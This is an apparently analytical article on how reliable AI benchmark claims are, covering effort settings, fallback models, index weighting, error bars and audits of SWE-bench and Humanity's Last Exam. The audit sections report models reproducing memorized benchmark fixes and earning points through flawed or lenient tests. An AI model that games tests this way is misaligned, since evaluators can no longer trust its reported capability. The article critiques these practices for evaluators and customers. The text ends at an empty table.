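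Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before the o3 preview. Epoch AI then announced the partnership without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know these details. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

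According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Neither the drop from 25% to 10% in Epoch AI's rerun nor the 10% itself shows whether OpenAI kept to this agreement. OpenAI could see most of the problems in the rerun, so o3 could have benefited there too if it had learned from the solutions. A better check would be to compare o3's score on the holdout problems with its score on others of similar difficulty.

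Both scores also came from a flawed test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12.

### The effects of effort and harness

The o3 case was unusual because the model had changed. But an evaluator can produce a gap of the same size with a single model by changing its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found such a gap in October 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, its composite index, which combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. Opus scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, and the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

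At maximum effort, Opus had the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured on the new version of its index. At low effort, it scored one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model, at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27 per task. Opus therefore gives slightly better results to a customer who can spend $10 on a task, but Sol gives far better results for a little over a dollar. A launch table that lists only each model's best score doesn't show that the better choice depends on the customer's budget.

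The effect of a model's effort setting also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several tests in its index that month, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest scores doubled from 10 points to 20. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest effort setting and 66 at its highest, which used 11 times as many output tokens.

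Testing a model at a higher effort setting can cost less. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored much higher than the run at medium effort, which cost $48,090, possibly because a model that works out a puzzle sooner needs fewer moves to finish it. Every run in the other harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, cost less than any run in the standard one. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the one that preserves its reasoning.

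These savings support OpenAI's complaint that the standard harness handicaps its models. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the complaint when OpenAI first made it about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Chollet said a harness must not be "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but general settings that any customer can turn on are acceptable. He conceded that models from different companies might then run under different settings, but thought this was fine if evaluators clearly reported the settings and the cost.

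This is a sensible rule for a claim about a product, because customers can use the same settings. OpenAI goes further and recommends comparing models with tests run on its settings, since these best match how its models run in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. However, many businesses use the models through their own software, and they will get the higher performance only if they turn on the same features. The gap between the two harnesses' results shows these businesses how much the settings improve performance.

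### What counts as Claude Fable 5's score

In June 2026, evaluators had trouble telling which model they were testing. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, while evaluators who used the API had to decide how to treat refusals.

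Fallback was easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log rather than in the answer. An evaluator who did not search the logs would have credited Fable with work that Opus had done.

Evaluators dealt with this in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) let Opus answer the flagged prompts and published the combined score of 64.9 on its index, nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's model. Opus took over in about 8% of tasks. Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the two figures are compatible because benchmarks contain a larger share of difficult science questions than ordinary use does.

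In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI reported that it had also started with a fallback model, using Opus as a backup because the API refused many prompts, especially those about biology and cybersecurity. It published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's score on the overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

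If Opus supplied all the answers that make up this difference, it gave about 40% of the correct answers in Fable's higher score. The 93.18% is therefore a poor measure of how well Fable itself answers science questions. The 55.56% is also a poor measure, because nobody knows how many of the refused questions Fable could have answered.

Agents' Last Exam, the test of multistep professional work, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable had completed alone. Fable passed 22.8% of those tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. The figures for the whole test, including Opus's contributions, were 22.0% and 24.0%. Fable was slightly behind either way, so the choice of method did not change the order in this case.

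ARC Prize did not produce a verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize tests models on private puzzles and requires developers not to retain any of the data, so it declined to run Fable 5 on them. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Both of Vals AI's GPQA scores for Fable are open to objection as measures of its capability. One credits Fable with another model's answers, and the other marks it wrong on questions it never received. Agents' Last Exam avoids both problems by comparing Fable with its rivals only on the tasks Fable completed alone. However, the safeguards don't block tasks at random, and a science test covers much less of science without the questions that touch on biology or cybersecurity.

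The other view is that a score should reflect what customers receive, which depends on how they access the model. The combined score is right for someone who uses Anthropic's app, and the lower score is right for a company that uses the API without fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* favors measuring what users can count on in practice, but notes that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, which would make either score outdated.

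The second view is more persuasive for a launch claim, because developers address these claims to customers, who cannot buy Fable without its safeguards. A combined score is fair evidence about the service as long as the evaluator names both models and says how often the weaker one answered. But if Anthropic claims to have built the most capable model, the score has to come from that model alone.

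The obvious way to test that claim is to run Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the extra safeguards. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent evaluators could not test it. The same obstacle applies to any model that a developer keeps private or offers only to selected users. In November, evaluators without special access could not repeat Mythos 5.2's leading scores either.

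Fallback has since become a normal part of testing Anthropic's strongest models. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, weaker Claude models produced about 4% of the output tokens. That figure isn't comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. Artificial Analysis's page for the current model, titled *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, gives Fable 5.2 with its backup a score of 65, the highest on the index, at an average cost of $26.54 per task.

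### The first independent results for GPT-6.2

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the day they came out. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes the release as an upgrade for professional work, coding and computer use at a lower cost. OpenAI promised "cleaner code style", and Newsroom America reported that it also claimed better work on websites, games and 3D design. OpenAI also said that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. This comparison between the two new models does not show that either is better at coding than the model it replaced.

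Artificial Analysis made that comparison with its Coding Agent Index, which is separate from the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it dropped 14 points on one test, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. Its answers on that test were more likely to omit key facts. OpenAI would have little basis for blaming the harness, because Artificial Analysis ran the models in OpenAI's own Codex. It also set them to maximum effort.

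The same results supported several of OpenAI's other claims. Astra had the top score on Terminal-Bench-Science, as OpenAI had said. In a test of interactive 3D experiences, human graders rated Astra's work above Claude Fable 5.2's. At several effort settings, no other model Artificial Analysis had tested scored higher on coding for the same cost or less. Astra also gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index and moved into second place, behind Fable 5.2. A customer who saw only that gain might assume that Astra had become better at coding too.

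The flat coding score does not disprove the claim about cleaner code, because a model can write more readable code without completing more tasks. Someone would have to test readability directly. The score was also measured at maximum effort, so there could still be gains at lower settings. But on this evidence, a programmer who already uses GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort has no reason to expect GPT-6.2 to solve more problems, and price is the better reason to switch.

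## How rankings are built and when a lead exceeds chance

The Intelligence Index is an average over several kinds of work, so GPT-6.2 Astra could gain 5 points on it without getting better at coding. To check a claim to first place, a reader needs to know what the average includes and whether the lead over the next model is larger than chance would produce.

### Nine tests, one number

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index on October 27, 2026. It has nine tests in four groups, and each group makes up 25% of the total.

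| Group | Test | Weight | Tasks | Best result at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | 91 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1812 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across office software) | 5% | 657 | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 100 | Meta's Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
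| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 40 | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong guesses) | 15% | 3,000 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 10% | 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

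Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, both at maximum effort. Opus had the best result on three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but finished 12 points behind Opus overall. A customer with only one kind of work may therefore be better off with a model ranked well below first.

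Artificial Analysis chose the equal split, and it has used different weights before. In version 4.1, released in June, tests of agents counted for 34% and tests of general knowledge for 18%.

Choices other than the weights also affect the ranking. Results on AA-Briefcase are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. To put them on the same scale as the other tests, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Sonnet's 1812 becomes 65.6%. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points to the test score and, at the test's official weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the same lead without changing the weight.

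Dropping easy questions also increases a test's influence on a ranking. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, Astra scored 72% and Opus 61%. If both models can also solve the 30 easy problems, the gap on the full test is 6 points instead of 11. Problems that every strong model solves can't separate the models, which is a good reason to drop them. But a reader who sees only the test's 10% weight won't know how much the choice of problems adds to its influence.

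### If science counted for half

A small change in the weights would put Astra first. Within the science group, Terminal-Bench-Science counts for 60% and CritPt for 40%. Opus scored 59% and 61% on the two tests, and Astra scored 63% and 72%, so their science scores are:

- Opus: 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8
- Astra: 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 72 = 66.6

Science makes up a quarter of each model's total. Taking it out leaves the average for the other three groups:

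- Opus: (58 − 0.25 × 59.8) / 0.75 = 57.4
- Astra: (57 − 0.25 × 66.6) / 0.75 = 53.8

Now let science count for 50% and the other three groups share the rest equally:

- Opus: 0.5 × 59.8 + 0.5 × 57.4 = 58.6
- Astra: 0.5 × 66.6 + 0.5 × 53.8 = 60.2

Astra leads by 1.6 points. The two models tie when science has a weight of about 35%, and Astra leads at any higher weight.

The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so each true score could be up to half a point higher or lower. Even if all the rounding favored Astra, it would still lead by 0.6 points under the new weights.

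The effort settings are a bigger problem. Astra scored 72% on CritPt at high effort, while its 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science and its index score of 57 come from maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' announcement has no maximum-effort CritPt score for Astra. With the published figures, the reversal holds if that score is above 60%, or above 67% if the rounding also went entirely against Astra.

Recalculating the whole index from its parts would be less reliable, because the parts may not add up to the official score. Raschka, who includes the index in an online gallery of model designs, explains that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses for a model's total, but the rating on the model's public page can change later.

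### Why two indexes disagreed in October

Another independent index had a different leader. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* shows Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on the Vals Index on October 6, 2026, at 68.90%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.13%. Google cited this first-place ranking when it released Argon to the public a week later, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Argon scored 50, eight points behind Opus.

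Most of the disagreement comes from what the two indexes include. Vals AI's *Vals Index* covers four sectors and weights them by their share of US economic output. Finance and insurance account for about 8.0% of output, the information sector (which stands in for coding) for 5.6%, legal services for 1.2%, and accounting and tax services for 0.5%. These shares add up to 15.3%, so finance makes up 52% of the index, coding 37%, legal work 8% and tax 3%. The index leaves out science, which makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index. Vals AI calls its weighting a "vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy. A sector's size is also a poor guide to how much of its work a model could do, or to what any one customer needs.

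Argon's first place depended heavily on one test, Finance Agent v2, which made up about 26% of the index. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, a log of its results, lists Argon at 65.40% on that test and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.59%. At that weight, the 6.8-point gap accounted for about 1.8 points of Argon's 1.9-point lead over Opus on the index.

On October 19, six days after Google's announcement, Vals AI updated the index with a new version of Finance Agent that had revised questions and a new panel of model graders. Opus scored 67.85% on the new version and Argon 67.66%. Argon fell to third on the index, behind Sonnet and Opus. Google's claim was accurate when it was made, but Argon lost the lead that supported it when the questions and graders changed.

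The Intelligence Index changed just as quickly, so a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on another. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on September 30 that Argon and Astra were tied at 53. Four weeks later, on version 5, Astra was seven points ahead. Astra had scored 61.2 in OpenAI's launch table in early September, so its score fell by eight points and then rose by four while Artificial Analysis replaced tests.

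Vals AI's results also show that the choice of tests can change the ranking, even when the same evaluator runs them. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Vals AI's separate science index and seventh on the Vals Index. Sonnet 5.5 led the Vals Index at the time but ranked 20th on an index of legal work. By November 25, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Vals Index with 70.06%, although it had scored only 5.0% on Harvey's legal benchmark, compared with Argon's 27.1%. That benchmark makes up 4% of the index, so a law firm could easily miss the weakness.

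Two indexes can have different leaders even on a test they share. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67%, while Vals AI put Opus ahead of Kimi, 65.15% to 63.64%. Vals AI ran each of the 66 tasks three times per model, so Opus succeeded in only three more of its 198 attempts than Kimi did. The evaluators may have used different harnesses or settings, but a gap that small could easily be luck.

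### How large an error to expect

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its makers could have chosen, and a different selection might favor a different model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

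The 74.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified is a useful example. On all 500 tasks, its standard error would be √(0.749 × 0.251 / 500), or 1.9 points. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% has the same standard error. For two models tested on separate sets of tasks, the errors combine like this:

error of the difference = √(error A² + error B²)

This gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, so the interval for GPT-5's advantage runs from −5.0 to +5.8 points. Because that range includes zero, a lead of 0.4 points doesn't show that GPT-5 is better.

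Using the 477 tasks that OpenAI actually ran for GPT-5 raises the error from 2.75 to 2.78 points, which makes no practical difference.

### When both models answer the same questions

The calculation above is too pessimistic if both models take the same test. Some tasks are hard for every model, and a set with many of them lowers both scores without changing the gap much. Miller recommends working with the difference on each task instead. For a test marked pass or fail, his formula becomes:

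paired error = √((d − D²) / n)

Here d is the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails, and D is the difference between the two scores. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, D² is small enough to ignore, so if d were 10% on the 500 tasks, the paired error would be √(0.10 / 500), or about 1.4 points. If d were 20%, it would be 2.0 points. Calculating the actual value of d requires both models' results on every task.

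In the 10% case, the models would disagree on 50 tasks, and a lead of 0.4 points would mean that GPT-5 won 26 of them and Opus 24. Fifty tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 89% of the time.

The same formulas can be applied to two of Opus 5.5's leads over GPT-6 Astra, which are both 4 points:

| Comparison | Tasks | Lead | Unpaired error | Paired error, if models disagree on 10% of tasks | Lead needed for significance, if paired |
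|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Opus's lead of 46% to 42% on FrontierCode is not significant on either calculation. The errors in that row are upper limits, because FrontierCode's partial credit for code that passes its essential checks reduces the error, as does Artificial Analysis's averaging of three attempts at each task. On HLE-Diamond, the same 4-point lead is significant if the models disagree on fewer than about 40% of the questions, which is likely for two strong models.

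Miller uses an invented example to show that counting wins can mislead. A model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. But the third test has 5,000 questions, and Galleon's lead there is the only statistically significant one.

All these errors account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for bias from a harness that suits one model better or from different effort settings. Adding tasks does not correct this bias and can make a biased result look more certain.

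### Repeated attempts and related questions

Repeated attempts at each question reduce the error only up to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, making two attempts per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and making four cuts it by half. In that example, no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

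Evaluators often need more tasks than they have. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, under fairly favorable assumptions, including that results don't vary between attempts. Only two of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index are that large. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, each attempted three times. Under Miller's assumptions for a test whose answers do vary, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect on it with the same 80% chance is about 11.5 points.

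The small tests also make the total less certain. If each task counted as a single pass-or-fail attempt, the two science tests alone would add a standard error of about 1.2 points to Opus's index score. Repeated attempts would reduce this to perhaps 0.8. Comparing two models on the same tasks also reduces the error of the difference between them, but seven other tests add more error. Opus's one-point lead over Astra is therefore too small to show which model would score higher on a new set of tasks.

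Related questions can make a test much less informative than its size suggests. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of the same 250 problems into different languages. A model that fails a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. Miller treats each problem and its translations as a cluster, and includes the correlation between scores within a cluster when calculating the variance. When he did this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it roughly tripled.

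AA-Briefcase may have the same problem, and no test in the index has a larger weight. Its 91 tasks come from four business scenarios, and tasks within a scenario share files and background. If a model that misunderstands one company's accounts does badly on all the tasks that use them, the test provides much less information than 91 independent tasks would.

### What NIST recommends

In 2026, NIST published a report called *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the report addresses evaluators' tendency to leave their assumptions unstated, mix up different measures of performance, or fail to quantify uncertainty.

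One measure the report separates out is accuracy on the benchmark itself, and this distinction affects the error bar. Someone who cares only about how a model does on FrontierCode's 132 tasks needs to account only for variation between attempts. Someone who wants to claim that the model is better at coding in general also has to account for luck in the choice of tasks.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analyze benchmark results with statistical models called generalized linear mixed models. These can estimate how hard each question is and how well each AI model performs, and can show how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Evaluators can also use the difficulty estimates to find questions worth checking, such as one that strong AI models fail and weak ones pass. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary for general readers, says the researchers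 analyzed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks.

Miller's formulas are simpler and need no special software, so developers have little excuse for leaving error bars out of a launch table. Yet *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) cites a finding by Arias and colleagues that the share of language-model evaluation papers with statistical validation fell from 32.6% to 28.0%. Some evaluators do show error bars, including Vals AI and Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Both draw bars that extend one standard error in each direction, about half the length of a 95% interval. Two such bars can fail to overlap even when the difference between the models is not significant.

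### Picking the best of many comparisons

The usual threshold for significance assumes that the evaluator planned one comparison. A developer that runs many tests and advertises the best result is much more likely to find a lead that is due to chance.

If two models are equally capable, the first has a 2.5% chance of a significant lead on any one test. Its chance of at least one such lead is 32% on 15 independent tests (1 − 0.975¹⁵) and 64% on 40. Miller's paper does not deal with this problem, but a simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 tests, a lead would have to be 2.9 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant. To apply the correction, a reader has to know how many tests the developer ran, including any it left out of the announcement.

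A consistent lead across many tests is harder to attribute to luck. In Anthropic's November table, one of its two new models led on 13 of 15 rows. If each row were a fair coin toss, 13 or more wins would happen about once in 270 tables. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall result, but the table could still be biased, because Anthropic chose the rows and the effort settings differed.

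Picking the top model from a long list causes a similar error. If ten models are equally good and their scores each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 3 points above the models' true level. If an evaluator tested the winner again on new tasks, its score would probably fall.

Many rankings are close enough for this to matter. The top twelve models on Vals AI's 256-scenario test of financial coaching are within 2.4 points of each other. Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered the Vals Index in November in second place with 70.87%, 0.02 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. After Vals AI regraded one of the coding tests more strictly, Sonnet was ahead by 0.2 points.

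### When a real lead matters

A statistically significant lead may still be too small to affect anyone's work. For example, with enough questions, an evaluator could show that one model answers just 0.1% more of them correctly than another.

Price often matters more than a small lead. On November 25, Fable 5.2 was 0.8 points ahead of Neon on the Vals Index but cost $17.94 per test, compared with $7.40 for Neon. Even if that lead isn't due to chance, most customers would need a good reason to pay more than twice as much for it. A lead may also be short-lived. On Epoch AI's composite index, which gives a range with each score, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much longer than three months.

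A difference that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. Opus's 4-point lead on FrontierCode could be luck, but it could also be a real advantage that 132 tasks are too few to confirm. An advantage of that size would be useful to a company that makes thousands of code changes a year, and probably more useful than the better-established lead on HLE-Diamond's exam questions. The company could test for it by giving both models several hundred tasks from its own backlog and comparing the results task by task.

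## Audits of the tests themselves

Error bars account for chance, but not for mistakes in how a benchmark marks answers. Auditors look for these mistakes by examining the questions, answer keys and grading programs. They have found serious faults in some of the benchmarks that developers cite most often at launch.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took bug reports from 12 public Python projects and graded models with the tests that the projects' programmers had written for each fix. Some of those tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI named this subset SWE-bench Verified and cited it when launching GPT-5.

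OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

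The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details the description doesn't require | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for functions the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

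One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task in the bug report is to produce diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a working fix with a different function name fails. A wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its programmers fixed three bugs at once and their tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one.

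OpenAI audited the tasks that were most likely to have flaws, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even an excellent model will keep failing a test that rejects correct fixes, so faulty tasks will be unusually common among those that a strong model fails.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum error rate, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Some of those may have tests that are too lenient, or strict tests that o3 passed from memory. Even so, 16.4% is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

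GPT-5 led Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points, or two tasks, on a benchmark with at least 82 flawed tasks. If the flawed tasks had been impossible to solve, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% would already have been close to that limit.

### What the models had memorized

OpenAI noticed, however, that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 flawed tasks that its researchers considered almost unsolvable. These tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. One of them, from the web software Django, requires a setting called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained a reference to Django adding this setting around version 4.1. Some of the passes may have been good guesses, but the Django case is hard to explain without some knowledge of the later code.

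OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash directly for memorization. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests, and had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns to see how much the model could recall. A second model rated how much new information the answers revealed. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had given away the answer, and its staff read the examples it published.

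All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix from a short piece of a bug report. Opus 4.5 named the file and method that the programmers had changed and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much of any score came from memory, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce. OpenAI did find evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew the details that the flawed tests required. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same.

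### SWE-bench Pro

In the same article, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix. Over eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark with 731 tasks. An automated filter screened all the tasks and flagged 286 for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis.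 They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Because these are shares of the whole benchmark, the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%. By that measure, the replacement had about twice the share of faulty tasks as the test it replaced, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI chose the tasks for review differently for the two benchmarks.

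As before, some tests demanded unstated details, and some descriptions left out requirements. OpenAI also found misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little, so that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers identified inadequate tests of this kind as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

At least 7.7 points of the best score, 80.3%, must have come from these faulty tasks, because only 72.6% of the tasks are sound by the lower count. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 14.4 points. A model may earn such points by guessing what the test requires, reproducing a memorized fix, or submitting an incomplete solution that the test fails to catch.

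In at least one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a function that should report whether a value is absent from a list. The original programmers mistakenly made it report the opposite and later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, so a model fails if it writes the function correctly.

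Datacurve, a coding-data company, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests grade solutions incorrectly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, in May 2026 Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks from the benchmark. A model grader then judged whether each solution worked. The tests had rejected 24% of the solutions the grader judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong.

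Errors like these make strong and weak models look more alike. Suppose model A really solves 70% of the tasks and model B 60%:

- A: 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 8.5% = 55.8%
- B: 0.60 × 76% + 0.40 × 8.5% = 49.0%

If the errors affect both models equally, the ten-point gap shrinks to less than seven. But if A happens to choose the function names that the tests expect more often than B does, the errors could make A appear to be ahead when it isn't.

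Datacurve's 900 attempts involve only 30 tasks, and a faulty test is likely to reject many attempts at the same task. If so, the standard error of the 24% figure could be around 8 points. The model grader may also have made mistakes. Datacurve was also launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3%. Still, OpenAI's audit used a different method and also found widespread faults, so the general finding does not depend on Datacurve.

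Models can also score highly on some benchmarks without solving the tasks, and even code that passes a sound test may not be good enough to use.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote them for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The organizers accepted only questions that leading models could not reliably answer. The two organizations and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check.

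A filter like this also concentrates mistakes. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have the wrong answer in the key. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes those and keeps the other 190. If no model makes the same mistake as the key, the filter also keeps all 50 faulty questions, and their share rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers could remove such questions, but the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

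FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, used human experts and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published work. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam, so this result does not necessarily apply to mathematics, which makes up 41%.

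The exam's makers responded with lower estimates. They had recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions, then discussed apparent errors with the students and question writers until everyone agreed. The final rate of disagreement with the answer key was 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single expert's dissent made a question disputed. The higher figure is close to FutureHouse's result.

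The exam's makers argue that a single reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that confirms the answer, which is a good reason to use several reviewers. Their other argument is less reassuring. They say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. Such an answer may be correct, but a model that disagrees with it may be relying on the best published evidence, and nobody outside the laboratory can tell which is right. Even the makers' own figure of 15.4% is larger than most of the leads that developers advertise.

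Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba tried to repair the exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions correct only the notation or the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. But among the revised questions whose answers had faults, the most common fault in every subject was an incorrect answer.

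Seven models then took both versions of the text-only questions, with these scores in percent:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions only, original | Revised questions only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
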